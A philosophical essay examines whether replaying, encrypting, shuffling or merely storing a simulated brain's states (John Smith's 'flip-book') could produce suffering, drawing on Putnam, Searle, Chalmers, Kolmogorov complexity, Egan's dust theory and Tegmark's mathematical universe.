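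Searle similarly claims in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he says, it is also running any program that a brain runs.

He thinks this follows from how people define computers. A carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody claims you could build one out of pigeons. A computer only needs states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, so you could build one out of pigeons.

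### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched the rock to only one run of the automaton. The rock went from *a* to *b* on this occasion, but if the sun had come out at 12:03, it might have gone into some state that isn't on the list. Putnam's argument about causes assumes that we know everything that acts on the rock during the next minute, which almost amounts to assuming what the rock will do. The mapping also leaves out any state of the automaton that didn't occur in that run. Under the three-bit mapping, no state of the rock corresponds to 011, so there is no fact about what the rock would have done after 011.

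The book fails for the same reasons. A reader turns pages more reliably than the weather changes a rock, but changing one page wouldn't change the next. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life might go through the same states as he did without being a cognitive system. Print can be decoded far more naturally than a rock, but decoding it can't make one page cause the next.

People who think that flipping the book causes suffering, because the right states in the right order are enough, can't use this reply. If they exclude the rock because it only matches a trace, they must exclude the book for the same reason. Bishop claims only that every open system goes through the trace of an automaton over some limited time, which Chalmers can accept. But Bishop also argues that unused alternatives make no difference to experience. If he is right, and only the trace is left to determine experience,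 there is as much reason to think the rock is in agony as there was to think the computer was.

Someone who relies on actual causes instead of alternatives can also point out that, in the simulation, one neuron's signal made another fire, while Putnam's mapping doesn't pick out any part of the rock as either neuron.

Chalmers arrives at a similar requirement after strengthening Putnam's rock example. He adds a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays where somebody sets it. Each dial setting gives the rock a new series of states, so there are enough to match the automaton states that never occurred. The rock then satisfies every conditional for any automaton without input. The desk index with two wheels of cards passed the same way.

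Adding input helps less than one might hope. For example, a program might test whether each number it receives is prime and then output zero whatever the result. A machine that only outputs zero will also implement that program if it has a dial and a memory that records its inputs. Chalmers relies on his requirement about separate parts to exclude such cases.

A few absurd systems still qualify. If every part of a system keeps a record of every other part, a clever mapping can make the system implement almost anything, but the records grow enormously. A system with three parts becomes about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in 100 steps. A system with one part for each of John Smith's 120 trillion synapses would, within five milliseconds, need more atoms than the observable universe contains. Chalmers thinks even these systems shouldn't count. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition,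 but he doesn't claim to know how to define that precisely.

### What is left of Searle's objection

Searle grants that a tighter definition of computation, one that mentions causes, could probably avoid the conclusion that everything, including the wall, runs every program. His deeper objection is that physics contains no 0s and 1s. Somebody has to assign them, so he concludes that no physical system is a computer in its own right, and that computation can't explain what a brain does by itself.

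Philosophers still disagree about whether computation depends on an observer. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that computation is an observer-dependent description, so being able to describe a system as computing gives no reason to think it conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) accepts that symbols assigned from outside depend on an observer, but holds that a computational state is defined by what it does within the mechanism, whatever anyone calls it.

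The three-bit machine shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose a high voltage stands for 1. The machine then sets its first bit to 1 when the last two bits differ. If a high voltage stands for 0 instead, the same circuit sets the first bit to 1 when the last two match. So the rule it follows depends on our labels, as Searle would expect. But the wires affect one another in the same way under either labelling. If experience depends on that pattern of effects, the labels don't matter.

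Kanai and Ma add a condition of this kind to implementation. They require the states in the mapping to be distinctions that affect how the system itself behaves, not groupings that an observer finds convenient. In the computer, the next logic gate responds to whether a voltage is high or low, so the machinery determines much of what the voltages mean. Only the reader responds to whether a printed character is a 0 or a 1, so nothing in the book itself determines what the characters mean.

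Even so, requiring the right causes may not be enough if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes work by Sutter and colleagues as effectively a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. With a suitable mapping, an experimenter can appear to have perfect control over a system, so that every question about what would have happened gets the right answer. Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would exclude many of these mappings, but he worries that it is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory as they run. It seems better to limit the mapping itself.

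### When the decoding does all the work

One way to limit a translation is to ask how much calculation it takes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) applies this test to a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. The laws of physics take each initial state of the water to a different final state. We can label the initial states with chess positions and the final states with good moves, so that each position leads to a good move.

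Suppose we wanted to use the waterfall to play chess. We would have to translate the position on the board into a state of the water, wait, and translate the resulting state back into a move. To choose labels that gave good moves, we would have to work out those moves ourselves. The paper conjectures that any chess program that uses a waterfall could be replaced by one that doesn't, which would play as well and need about the same time and memory. If the conjecture is true, it is an objective fact that the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess.

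Complexity theorists met the same difficulty when they tried to define the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. They call one problem at least as hard as another if a machine can translate the second into the first. If the machine can solve the second problem by itself, it doesn't need the first, and every problem counts as one of the hardest. To prevent this, they usually allow the machine very little memory. By the same reasoning, the claim that a waterfall is equivalent to a chess program is meaningful only if the machine that translates between them is too weak to play chess by itself.

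This test rules out the rock and the blank book. Nobody can write down the mapping from the rock to John Smith's agony without first having his 10,000 brain states, and the only practical way to get those is to run the simulation. A reader of the printed book only needs to know the notation, but that is because a computer has already calculated the brain states. The test therefore distinguishes the printed book from the rock, but it doesn't show whether flipping through the book repeats the agony.

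### One-time pads

The encrypted steps of the ladder fall between the printed book and the rock. We can print encrypted brain states as easily as a computer can play them back.

A one-time pad for a three-bit page is a random string of three bits. To encrypt the page, we XOR each of its bits with the corresponding bit of the pad, and we decrypt it the same way. Suppose the encrypted page reads 101. It decodes to 100, the machine's first state, with the pad 001, and to 010, the second state, with the pad 111. Each of the eight possible pads gives a different state, so the encrypted page is equally compatible with all eight states.

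The same is true of a page with 120 terabytes on it. One pad decodes it into the brain state of John Smith in agony, another into that of John Smith at lunch, and others into any other brain state that would fit in the space. If the pad was random and has been destroyed, nothing on the page gives a reason to prefer one of these readings over the others.

We can also work backwards by XORing any page of random bits with the bits that encode the agony, which gives a pad that decodes the page as agony. Putnam does essentially this to the rock. His mapping is as long as the trace because it has to contain the trace, and the rock only supplies states to map.

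A commenter on *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* argues that the mind is in the bits and the key together, so deleting either one deletes it. This is true of the information in a page encrypted with a one-time pad, since the page and the pad are each random on their own and we could swap their names without changing anything. But it is a strange account of where a pain is, because if the page were in Oslo and the pad in Lima, burning the pad would have to stop whatever was happening in Oslo.

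### Short keys

An ordinary cipher uses the same short key for any amount of data. The post uses AES, a standard cipher whose keys can be 256 bits long, which allows 2²⁵⁶ different keys. How many of them give a sensible reading of a page depends on how much redundancy the page has. English has some, which is why you can still read a sentence with a few letters missing. A brain state has some too, because most arrangements of numbers don't describe a brain that could work.

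Suppose each page has 1,000 bits of redundancy, meaning that only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length is a valid brain state. The true figure is probably much higher. With a good cipher, a wrong key produces what looks like a random string, so the expected number of wrong keys that give a valid state is about

2²⁵⁶ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁷⁴⁴,

or roughly 10⁻²²⁴. So the true state is almost certainly the only valid one that any key could produce. That remains so after everybody has lost the key. Finding it is another matter, since a machine that tried 10²⁴ keys a second would need about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years to try them all.

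As the key gets longer, the page changes from plain print to noise:

| Key length | Wrong keys expected to give a valid state | What someone without the key can do |
|---|---|---|
| No key | None | Read the page |
| 40 bits | 2⁻⁹⁶⁰ | Find the state by trying every key |
| 256 bits | 2⁻⁷⁴⁴ | Nothing in practice, though only one state fits |
| 1,000 bits | About 1 | Nothing in practice, and a second state may fit |
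| 1,010 bits | About 1,000 | Nothing, even with unlimited time |
| As long as the page | One for every other valid state | Nothing, even with unlimited time |

As we go down the table, the state becomes impossible to find in practice at around a hundred bits, and it stops being the only one that fits at around 1,000 bits. Both changes are gradual. Over the long range between them, the page has exactly one sensible reading, but nobody will ever discover it.

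### Whether hidden content can matter

One argument is that hidden suffering is still suffering. A man in pain in a soundproof cell is still in pain if the key to the cell is lost. By the same reasoning, if playing back John Smith's states hurts somebody, playing them back under a cipher should hurt somebody too, even if nobody could ever find out.

This is a good argument against the idea that pain disappears when people can no longer detect it. But the example starts with a man in the cell, and the question is whether there is anyone in the playback. Having only one sensible reading doesn't show that there is, because an encrypted diary of a terrible illness also has only one, and it doesn't contain a sick person.

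Experience also doesn't seem to be something that could depend on a page having only one reading. Suppose a page is encrypted with a 1,010-bit key, which leaves about 1,000 false readings. If a second page is encrypted with the same key, a wrong key must give valid states for both pages. Together they have 2,000 bits of redundancy, so the expected number of false readings drops to 2⁻⁹⁹⁰. The second page has made the first one unambiguous. But if flipping past the first page didn't hurt anybody before, adding another page to the book can't make it hurt somebody now.

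Anyone who thinks that playback causes suffering therefore faces an uncomfortable choice. If the key matters, then losing the slip of paper it is written on can end suffering somewhere else. If the key doesn't matter, then neither does the one-time pad, and a computer that writes random bytes to its memory may be torturing John Smith. The easiest way to avoid both conclusions is to deny that plain playback hurt him.

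### Computing on encrypted states

Encryption is more troubling when the computer does the calculation. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to the result of the same step in the original calculation. The method is too slow for many practical uses, but in principle a computer could simulate John Smith's whole brain this way.

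The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, credits his former student Andy Drucker with the obvious question. Suppose we simulate your brain under homomorphic encryption and hide the only key in another galaxy. Does shuffling what looks like gibberish produce your consciousness? (Aaronson describes the talk as entertainment and threatens to hunt down anyone who takes it seriously.)

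Unlike encrypted playback, this is a run, because replacing one encrypted bit with a proper encryption of its opposite would have effects that spread just as they would in an ordinary simulation. One commenter on the ladder was sure that streaming stored states is harmless but said they were really unsure about this case. *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* assumes that the encrypted computer would be conscious if the key were nearby. Someone who accepts that should probably also accept that the computer would be conscious if the key were in another galaxy, since moving the key doesn't change the computer.

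Another commenter concluded that if the key were long enough, every possible brain state would have a key that decrypts to it, so a single encrypted run might contain an astronomical number of John Smiths at once.

The three-bit machine shows how this could happen. Give it the encrypted state 101 and let it apply its usual rule, which takes it to 110. Then apply the same rule to the pads:

| Pad | Decoded state | Next pad | Next decoded state |
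|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 100 | 100 | 010 |
| 111 | 010 | 011 | 101 |

Both rows follow the machine's rule, and the rows for the other six pads would too, so one run of the machine can be decoded as eight different runs.

But whoever does the decoding has to apply the rule to the pad at every step, which is as much work as running the machine, as with the waterfall's chess. The trick also works only if the rule uses nothing but XOR. If the machine set its first bit with OR, running the pads through the rule would give wrong answers, and a brain certainly does more than XOR. Real homomorphic schemes can handle any operation, but their keys are short compared with a brain state, and by the arithmetic above, a false key would have almost no chance of giving a valid brain at every step. So the encrypted computer may well be running one John Smith, but there is little reason to think it is running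 many people.

### Measuring a decoding by its length

One commenter on the ladder suspected that our ethical judgments about these cases rely on some criterion of simplicity. Kolmogorov complexity is one way to make such a criterion precise. The complexity of a string *x*, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses must almost always be nearly as long as the list of results, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

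The conditional version, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when given *y*. If *y* is a French translation of *x*, the program still has to contain a good deal, but much less than it would without *y*.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses the conditional version against Putnam and concludes that a wall has roughly zero intelligence on the paper's measure. A wall's state at one moment largely determines its next state, so the next state adds little information, and relabelling the states afterwards doesn't change that.

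We can use the same idea to test decodings of the flip-book. Let *y* be the marks in the book and *x* the brain states that a decoding extracts from them. Under this proposal, a decoding counts only if it is much shorter than K(x). Otherwise, it could have produced the brain states with little or no help from the book.

The comparison needs to be with K(x), not with the length of the printed trace. If the transition rule is short, a program of little more than 120 terabytes can hold the rule and John Smith's first state, and print the entire trace from them. That program is about 10,000 times shorter than its output, but it is no shorter than K(x). K(x) therefore gives the right result, because the program would print the same trace if we gave it a blank book. If anyone suffers when the program runs, it is because the program is simulating him.

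Plain print passes the test easily, because a program that recognises the characters and parses the file format might take up a megabyte, compared with 120 terabytes for the state. Encrypted print passes almost as easily, since decryption adds only a few kilobytes for the cipher and 32 bytes for the key. Losing the key makes no difference, because Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program, however hard that program is to find. Noise fails, whether it comes from a rock or a one-time pad, because the decoding program has to contain the whole brain state.

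The proposal therefore draws its line between the last two steps of the ladder, where most people are surest that nothing bad remains. But it tests what the marks contain, so it gives the same result for a book that nobody has opened. Someone who uses it to show that flipping the book causes suffering still has to explain what the flipping adds.

### Objections to the length test

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths can differ by no more than a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. For ordinary languages, that amount is tiny compared with 120 terabytes. But the mathematics also allows a language in which the single letter Q means "print John Smith's agony", and in that language a very short program decodes any rock as John Smith in pain.

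We can reply that such a language is rigged, since describing it in any normal language would take 120 terabytes. This is sensible, and complexity theorists do something similar. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* points out that factoring a number would be trivial if people always wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors, and nobody thinks that this makes factoring easy. But the reply depends on what counts as a normal language. Chalmers considers the complaint that Putnam's states are unnatural, and doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could settle whether something has a mind. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) looks for a procedure to identify the automaton a system naturally implements, but it focuses mainly on whether people can use the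 system to compute.

The language matters much more when two readings are close. If silencing 10,000 particular neurons would take away John Smith's pain, a decoding could read the page correctly and then silence them. Listing those 10,000 neurons out of 86 billion takes about 46 kilobytes, so this decoding is also far shorter than the state it extracts, and it passes the test. The test therefore allows the same page to be read as a man in agony or as a man who feels fine.

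We could count only the shortest decoding. The one with agony would then be chosen, because it is 46 kilobytes shorter. But a language could cancel that difference with just a built-in command for reading brain files that leaves those neurons out. The test is good at telling a brain from noise, but much worse at what we need it for, which is telling a brain in pain from the same brain without pain.

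There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that outputs a given string. We can show that a string is simple by writing a short program for it, but we can almost never prove that no such program exists. So nobody could use the test to be sure that a book of apparent noise was noise and not John Smith's brain states encrypted with a lost key.

Finally, "much shorter" is vague. We could leave the left half of John Smith's brain in plain print and encrypt the right half with a one-time pad. The decoding would then be about half as long as the state. We could instead encrypt a tenth of his brain, or all but a thousandth, and the test has no cutoff. One response is to give longer decodings less moral weight instead of excluding them. But it is far from clear that a brain printed half in plain text and half in noise would involve half as much pain.

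## Order, speed and the book left unopened

A reader who flips through John Smith's book only turns the pages, and the ink stays the same. If her flipping makes somebody suffer, something about how she turns the pages must matter. One way to find out what matters is to change how she does it. She could take a year, start at the back, read the unbound pages in any order, lose nine pages out of ten, or leave the book unopened.

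### What the man in the book could notice

In Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham tries experiments like these on a simulation of himself, called a Copy. In one, the computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then works out the states in between from last to first. The Copy notices nothing odd, and the ten seconds seem to him to run forwards.

The argument behind the experiment is that a simulated man can't notice a change in the order or speed of his states, because the change doesn't alter what is in any of them. Whatever he notices at a given moment is part of his state at that moment, and so are his memories of earlier moments. If somebody drops the four-page book and picks up the pages as 101, 100, 110, 010, each page has the same bits as before, and anyone who knows the rule can sort them again. John Smith's 10,000 pages can fall in about 10³⁵⁶⁵⁹ different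 orders, and in all of them page 10,000 shows a man who remembers the last ten seconds in the usual sequence.

So the Copy couldn't detect the shuffling. That doesn't show he experiences anything during it, since the patient under anaesthetic can't detect the loss of her experience either. Egan explains in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers' questions, that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's first state already determines his last one. He would report ten ordinary seconds however the computer reached that state. Durham runs the experiments anyway, in case something surprises him.

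It is also doubtful that a computer could carry out the experiment. *Dust*, a web page about the novel, objects that nobody could calculate a final state, complete with memories, without first calculating the states that led to it. Egan says this is almost certainly right, and that he passed over the problem because the idea was already complicated enough. Some systems do let a computer skip steps. The three-bit machine repeats every seven steps, so after ten million steps it is in the same state as after three, which is 110. An algorithm called Hashlife can sometimes skip very large numbers of steps in the Game of Life, a simple cellular automaton, but Egan doubts that anything similar would work for a human body.

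He suggests that the computer could first work through the ten seconds in some obscure format and then produce the ordinary-looking states backwards. That is possible, but it spoils the experiment because the computer completes a run in the usual order before the backwards part begins. If the backwards part only translates the stored results, it is a kind of playback, and the first pass is enough to explain any experience the Copy had.

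### Pausing, reversing and shuffling

Delays are easier to accept than shuffling. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, imagines a machine that scans a traveller in Brussels, destroys him and rebuilds him in Helsinki a year later. The machine also scans and rebuilds any diary he carries, so the diary will contain no record of the delay. By the same reasoning, a computationalist should accept that a simulated person would have no record of a pause in the simulation.

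But the state before a pause still produces the state after it. The traveller has a bruise in Helsinki because he had one in Brussels. In a shuffled book, no page produces any other. The man inside can't detect either a pause or a shuffle, so if they differ, it must be in what causes what, which he can't observe.

Reversal can go either way. The three-bit machine's rule happens to be reversible, and the rule for going backwards is

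(a, b, c) → (b, c, a XOR c).

A machine that starts at 110 and applies this rule gets 101, then 010, then 100. Each state causes the next, so this is also a run, although it follows a different rule from the original. A reversible simulation of John Smith could start from his scream and work back to the injury. It is hard to say whether that would hurt anyone, because the parts of his brain would still affect one another, but the alarm would cause the injury instead of the other way round.

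A brain's rule is unlikely to be reversible, because brains lose information. A simulated neuron that doesn't respond to a weak signal may end up in the same state as one that received no signal. The OR rule also loses information. It turns both 010 and 011 into 101, so the earlier state can't be worked out from 101 alone. Even if the rule were reversible, flipping the book from back to front wouldn't run it in reverse, because the pages don't cause one another in either direction.

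### Dust

Durham draws a much larger conclusion from his experiments. A commenter on the LessWrong post *getting over dust theory* summarises it by asking why, if the world, including consciousness, is just a succession of states, it should matter that they occur one after another and in the same place. According to Egan's fictional *dust theory*, the states of a mind could be scattered across the universe and billions of years, in whatever matter happens to encode them, and still form a continuous life.

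If this is right, John Smith's book is unnecessary. Any large enough universe already contains specks of dust that we can read as each of his states, and according to the theory, nothing has to collect them. The theory therefore has the same problem with decodings as Putnam's rock, because there is so much dust, and there are so many ways to read it, that every possible mind exists somewhere.

Egan says he doesn't take the theory very seriously, though he has yet to hear a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds. His objection is based on observation. The universe obeys simple laws that hold everywhere, and it is far more orderly than it would need to be to contain observers who last for a while. If every arrangement of dust with such observers in it were real, those surrounded by chaos would outnumber those surrounded by order by billions to one. If only 100 independent details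 of your surroundings could each go right or wrong in the next second, there would be one arrangement in which they all went right and about 10³⁰ in which something went wrong.

This is a strong objection to the pure theory. A defender could reply that orderly arrangements count for more, but would then have to say why. The objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that a shuffled flip-book suffers, because someone can believe that without believing that all dust does. But they would need a reason, other than the presence of all the states, for attributing suffering to the book and not to all dust.

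Durham's plan to prove the theory has a mathematical problem. He wants to start a cellular automaton in a Garden-of-Eden configuration, a state that its rule could never have produced from an earlier one. If he later found himself living in that automaton, he thinks he could trace its history back to that state and rule out every other explanation of how he got there. The OR rule has two such states, 001 and 011. Its eight states lead to only six different successors, so some histories must merge. Egan credits the mathematician Yair Glasner with pointing out that any cellular automaton with a Garden of Eden also has some states with more than one possible past. Durham therefore might not be able to trace his history back to a single beginning.

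### Nine pages in ten

Keeping every tenth page of John Smith's book leaves 1,000 pages, one for every hundredth of a second. Once the djinn in Aguirre's story can directly compute the man's state at any moment, it faces the same question of whether he would suffer a tenth as much if it computed only a tenth of the time steps.

He shouldn't, if only because the number of pages depends on the length of the simulation's time steps. Running the same simulation in steps of a tenth of a millisecond would produce 100,000 pages for the same ten seconds, and it would be odd if that multiplied the agony by ten. But if the thinner book involves as much suffering as the full one, we can thin it again, to 100 pages, then ten, then one. The last page might show a man who remembers ten seconds of torture, and the djinn wonders whether that would count. It seems unlikely, because a memory of pain isn't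 the pain, and somebody could have put the memory there without any torture.

Whether a single state can contain an experience depends partly on how brains work. William James and others called the short stretch of time that seems present to us the "specious present". A commenter on *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence*, a LessWrong post, estimates that it lasts roughly 0.025 to 0.25 seconds, or 25 to 250 pages of the book, and objects to dust theory on this ground. A subjective instant may take thousands or millions of neural events. If so, a stream of consciousness would be lost if it were divided into very short slices.

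Some evidence supports windows of about this size or longer. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen describes a study in which people watched a stream of vertical lines, some with a small offset to one side. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled each other out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When there were three, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the second and third were much closer together. This suggests that the brain gathers visual information over a fixed window and then updates what the person sees. In John Smith's book, one such window would take up about 450 pages. Not everyone finds the evidence for discrete windows persuasive.

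Someone who believes in single-state experience could answer that the last of the 450 pages might be enough on its own, because it contains the result of all that gathering. But the earlier activity produced that result, and it is unclear whether the experience is in the result or in the activity. A tune, for example, isn't contained in its last note, even though that note comes after all the others.

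If experience needs a stretch of time, something has to connect the pages. It might be the reader turning them one after another, or their contents, since each page records memories of the pages before. Or the connection might require each state to cause the next.

| What happens to the book | Does turning join the pages in order? | Do their contents join them? | Do causes join them? |
|---|---|---|---|
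| Someone turns the pages slowly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone turns them backwards | Only in reverse | Yes | No |
| Someone shuffles them | No | Yes | No |
| Nine in ten are missing | Yes, with gaps | Yes, with gaps | No |
| Nobody opens it | No | Yes | No |

Only someone who thinks the suffering depends on turning the pages can say that flipping through the book causes it. That view is also the least plausible of the three, because turning a page only changes which side of it faces the light. Anyone who thinks the suffering depends on the book's contents has to say the same about the closed book as about the open one.

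### At what point the suffering begins

The djinn also wonders whether the man begins to suffer when it evaluates a time step, when it solves the matrix problem behind its shortcut, or two steps before it finishes. Solving the problem only re-expresses the man's quantum state in different coordinates, which should have no physical effect. Perhaps the suffering began before the djinn had computed anything, when it chose the starting state and the law. By the end of Aguirre's story, the djinn is left with uncomputed mathematics that doesn't seem to suffer, and it can't say where the suffering went.

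Someone who thinks that experience depends on causes can answer that it disappeared when the djinn changed methods. The new method gives the same results without getting each state from the one before. Similarly, someone can work out that £100 at 5 per cent becomes £115.76 after three years by calculating 100 × 1.05³, without working out the balance after the second year. For an accountant, this is equivalent to calculating year by year, but an account that actually grew for three years had a balance after the second.

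A physicist could object that we can also describe a living brain in the djinn's coordinates, and it still feels pain. That's true, but describing the brain differently doesn't change how its neurons affect one another. The djinn, by contrast, has replaced the calculation itself with a different one, which may contain nothing that acts on anything else the way one neuron acts on the next.

### Whether slow flipping lengthens the pain

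At one page a second, a reader would need about two hours and 47 minutes to flip through ten seconds of John Smith's brain states. If the flipping causes suffering, it matters a good deal whether that suffering lasts ten seconds or nearly three hours.

Mogensen separates three things "how long" might mean. *Objective duration* is what a clock measures. *Judged duration* is how long the sufferer believes the pain lasted. This seems not to matter by itself, since someone who was in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing it was five. *Felt duration* is how fast time seems to pass. For example, a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took only a few seconds.

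On one theory, time seems slow in an accident because thoughts speed up relative to outside events. Slow flipping couldn't have this effect, because John Smith's thoughts and everything he perceives are on the same pages and slow down together. Ten seconds would still seem to him like ten seconds. If felt duration determines how bad a pain is, flipping the pages slowly wouldn't make his pain any worse.

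Mogensen argues that the speed of an ordinary simulation can affect how good or bad it is for the person who has the experiences, though many people find it obvious that it can't. He imagines that tiny probes record everything in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, computers simulate the whole of it, some in under an hour and some over decades. It is natural to think that these simulations are all equally good or bad, because they contain the same experiences. Against this, Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and another that feels the same pain for two. We can match each moment *t* of the shorter pain to the moment 2*t* of the longer one, and at no pair of matching moments could either mind tell which pain it was having. The longer pain still seems worse, so a difference can matter even if the sufferer can't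 detect it.

That is a good reply to anyone who argues from what the subject can notice, but it doesn't show that slowing a computation makes the suffering worse. An ordinary brain in pain for two seconds does about twice as much processing as one in pain for one second. When a computer runs Simone's life slowly, it carries out the same number of steps with more time between them. The longer pain in Mogensen's example might seem worse because we picture more going on.

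The definition of a Turing machine doesn't mention how long a step takes, but Mogensen denies that this makes timing irrelevant to a mind that consists of computation. He argues that the definition is incomplete, because conscious experience takes time and leaving time out of a model of it doesn't make time irrelevant. This seems right, although it leaves open how timing matters.

The flip-book adds a complication, because a page that lies open does nothing. If its state produces experience for as long as it faces upwards, a reader who leaves the book open over a weekend leaves someone in agony for the whole weekend. If only the turning produces experience, 10,000 turns of half a second each produce 83 minutes of it, whether she finishes that afternoon or next year. Mogensen describes a similar choice about brains. Consciousness might hold one content until the next replaces it, as an LCD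 screen does, or it might come in short bursts separated by gaps of unconsciousness that nobody notices. If it comes in bursts, widening the gaps wouldn't lengthen anyone's pain. So someone who thinks that slow flipping prolongs the agony has to accept that objective duration counts and also that a motionless page keeps producing pain, and the second claim is very hard to believe.

### The closed book

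If a motionless page can produce suffering, it isn't obvious why the book would need to be opened. In a LessWrong exchange about a stack of pages that describes people, one writer thought the stack clearly produced no experience, because the people on the pages couldn't feel time passing. Someone replied that this only means their time isn't ours. The first writer then asked what determines their time, and why it should correspond to a direction in our space.

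The answer about time also appears in a comment on *The conscious tape*, another LessWrong post. The post argues that if consciousness is something a machine computes, only the output matters, and a static tape with the same information should be as conscious as the machine. The writer finds this hard to accept, but also thinks that computationalists can't say the process matters, because a computational analysis concerns only results. The commenter wasn't troubled by this and said that time is inside the tape.

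That dilemma depends on an odd definition of computationalism. Computer scientists care about processes as well as results, so they distinguish two ways of sorting a list even when both give the same list. A computationalist can therefore say that experience requires performing the computation. Another commenter objected that a history of consciousness doesn't seem to be the same as consciousness, just as a full log of a program isn't the program. But the same commenter would have accepted that a machine replaying the log reproduced the experience, which raises the question of what the replaying adds.

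Another participant in the discussion took this further and asked whether it would be enough to write down a Turing machine's first state and start a counter. If the machine has no inputs, its whole future is fixed, so the first state and the number *N* specify its state at step *N*. A reply pointed out that the same reasoning applies to a patient in a coma, and nobody would start a stopwatch beside the bed and declare the patient well. The counter doesn't do any of the things that the numbers stand for. Moravec (1998) accepts the argument in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, which Egan calls essentially identical to dust theory. He argues that a clock simulates a complex world if someone has a book that gives the state of the world at each tick. The clock is then unnecessary too, since a reader can go through the book at any pace.

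The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that a computer could simulate a world by storing its entire history, with time as a fourth dimension, instead of computing it step by step. The world's inhabitants should find it just as real, however the data is stored, even if it is compressed. Tegmark thinks a fairly short program might generate our own universe and others like it, in which case the complete description would probably fit on a memory stick and need no processor.

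Because the book can be compressed, this argument can count against the closed book as well as for it. John Smith's book compresses to its first page and the transition rule, so if the full book contains his agony and the format is irrelevant, the page and rule contain it too. Tegmark finds it absurd that the existence of the memory stick could affect whether the world it describes is real. He also points out that time inside a simulation needn't match time in the computer, but people who think a slow run can be conscious already accept that, and it isn't enough to show that no computing has to happen.

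A better argument for the closed book starts from the *block view* of time. Many philosophers and physicists believe that past, present and future are equally real, just as Paris and Tokyo are. On this view, the universe is a four-dimensional whole that doesn't change, since change is just a difference between one part of it and another. People in it still have experiences. So if a closed book contains no experience, the reason can't be that nothing in it moves.

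That much is true, but the moments in the block have causal relations that the pages lack. Your brain's state at noon depends on its state just before. One commenter in the exchange about the stack proposed finding the direction of time in any simulated world by imagining a computer inserted there to calculate prime numbers, and seeing where the answers appear. In our world, they appear later in the same place. In a realistic comic book, they should appear a few pages to the right, or to the left in Japanese manga. In John Smith's book, they wouldn't appear anywhere, however carefully someone drew the computer. The book does have causal relations, but they connect earlier and later states of the same sheet, as when page 400 is yellow this year because it was in the sun last year.

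Some people say that consciousness needs causes. Egan replies that the whole point of dust theory is that causality is nothing more than correlations between states. If he is right, the printed pages have causality too, because each page is correlated with the next exactly as the states of the run were.

This inference is hasty even for someone who shares his view of causes. David Hume held that all we ever observe in causation is regular patterns, but he meant patterns that hold across many cases. Whenever the three-bit machine's circuits hold 010, they next hold 101, but sheets of paper with 010 on them lie next to sheets with all sorts of things on them. The pages of John Smith's book follow his brain's rule only because somebody made this one book that way. So someone who thinks causes are patterns can still deny that one page causes the next, and dust theory needs a much weaker idea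 of causation than Hume's.

### Existing only in mathematics

The last step in the argument is to remove the book. *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* argues that the steps of a cellular automaton are "already there" before anyone runs it, just as the digits of pi are there before anyone calculates them. If the automaton would simulate a conscious brain, and running it makes no difference, then the experience exists because it is possible. The post calls this a nearly delusional form of belief and expresses some doubt about it.

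Tegmark develops the view by proposing that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same thing, so a mathematical structure that contains observers is a world to them even if nobody runs it or writes it down. Marchal reaches a similar position from computationalism, and says that some numbers "can dream" (Marchal 2015). He assumes that statements of arithmetic are true whether or not anyone or any universe exists, including statements about what a given program does. Some of these statements describe his universal dovetailer, which runs every program, so he concludes that arithmetic already contains every experience.

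Marchal's assumption about arithmetic is modest, and many people would accept it, but the step from there to experience is much larger. It can be true that a bridge with too few bolts would collapse under a train, but nobody drowns if the bridge is never built. In the same way, it may be a fact of mathematics that a certain program leads from an injury to a scream without anyone being hurt. A commenter on *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* calls the missing element actual occurrence. Marchal would answer that we only think physical occurrence is special because we are inside one of these structures. That answer is consistent, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the other structures contain anyone.

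The theory also has trouble explaining particular experiences. Standish points out that the dovetailer always includes every experience, so no difference in it corresponds to the difference between being in agony and eating lunch. To explain why someone has one experience and not another, the theory needs to weight them, and the weights must favour orderly worlds to avoid Egan's objection to dust. Tegmark suggests giving more weight to structures with shorter descriptions, but admits that the weights depend on how one writes the descriptions and that there is no obvious choice.

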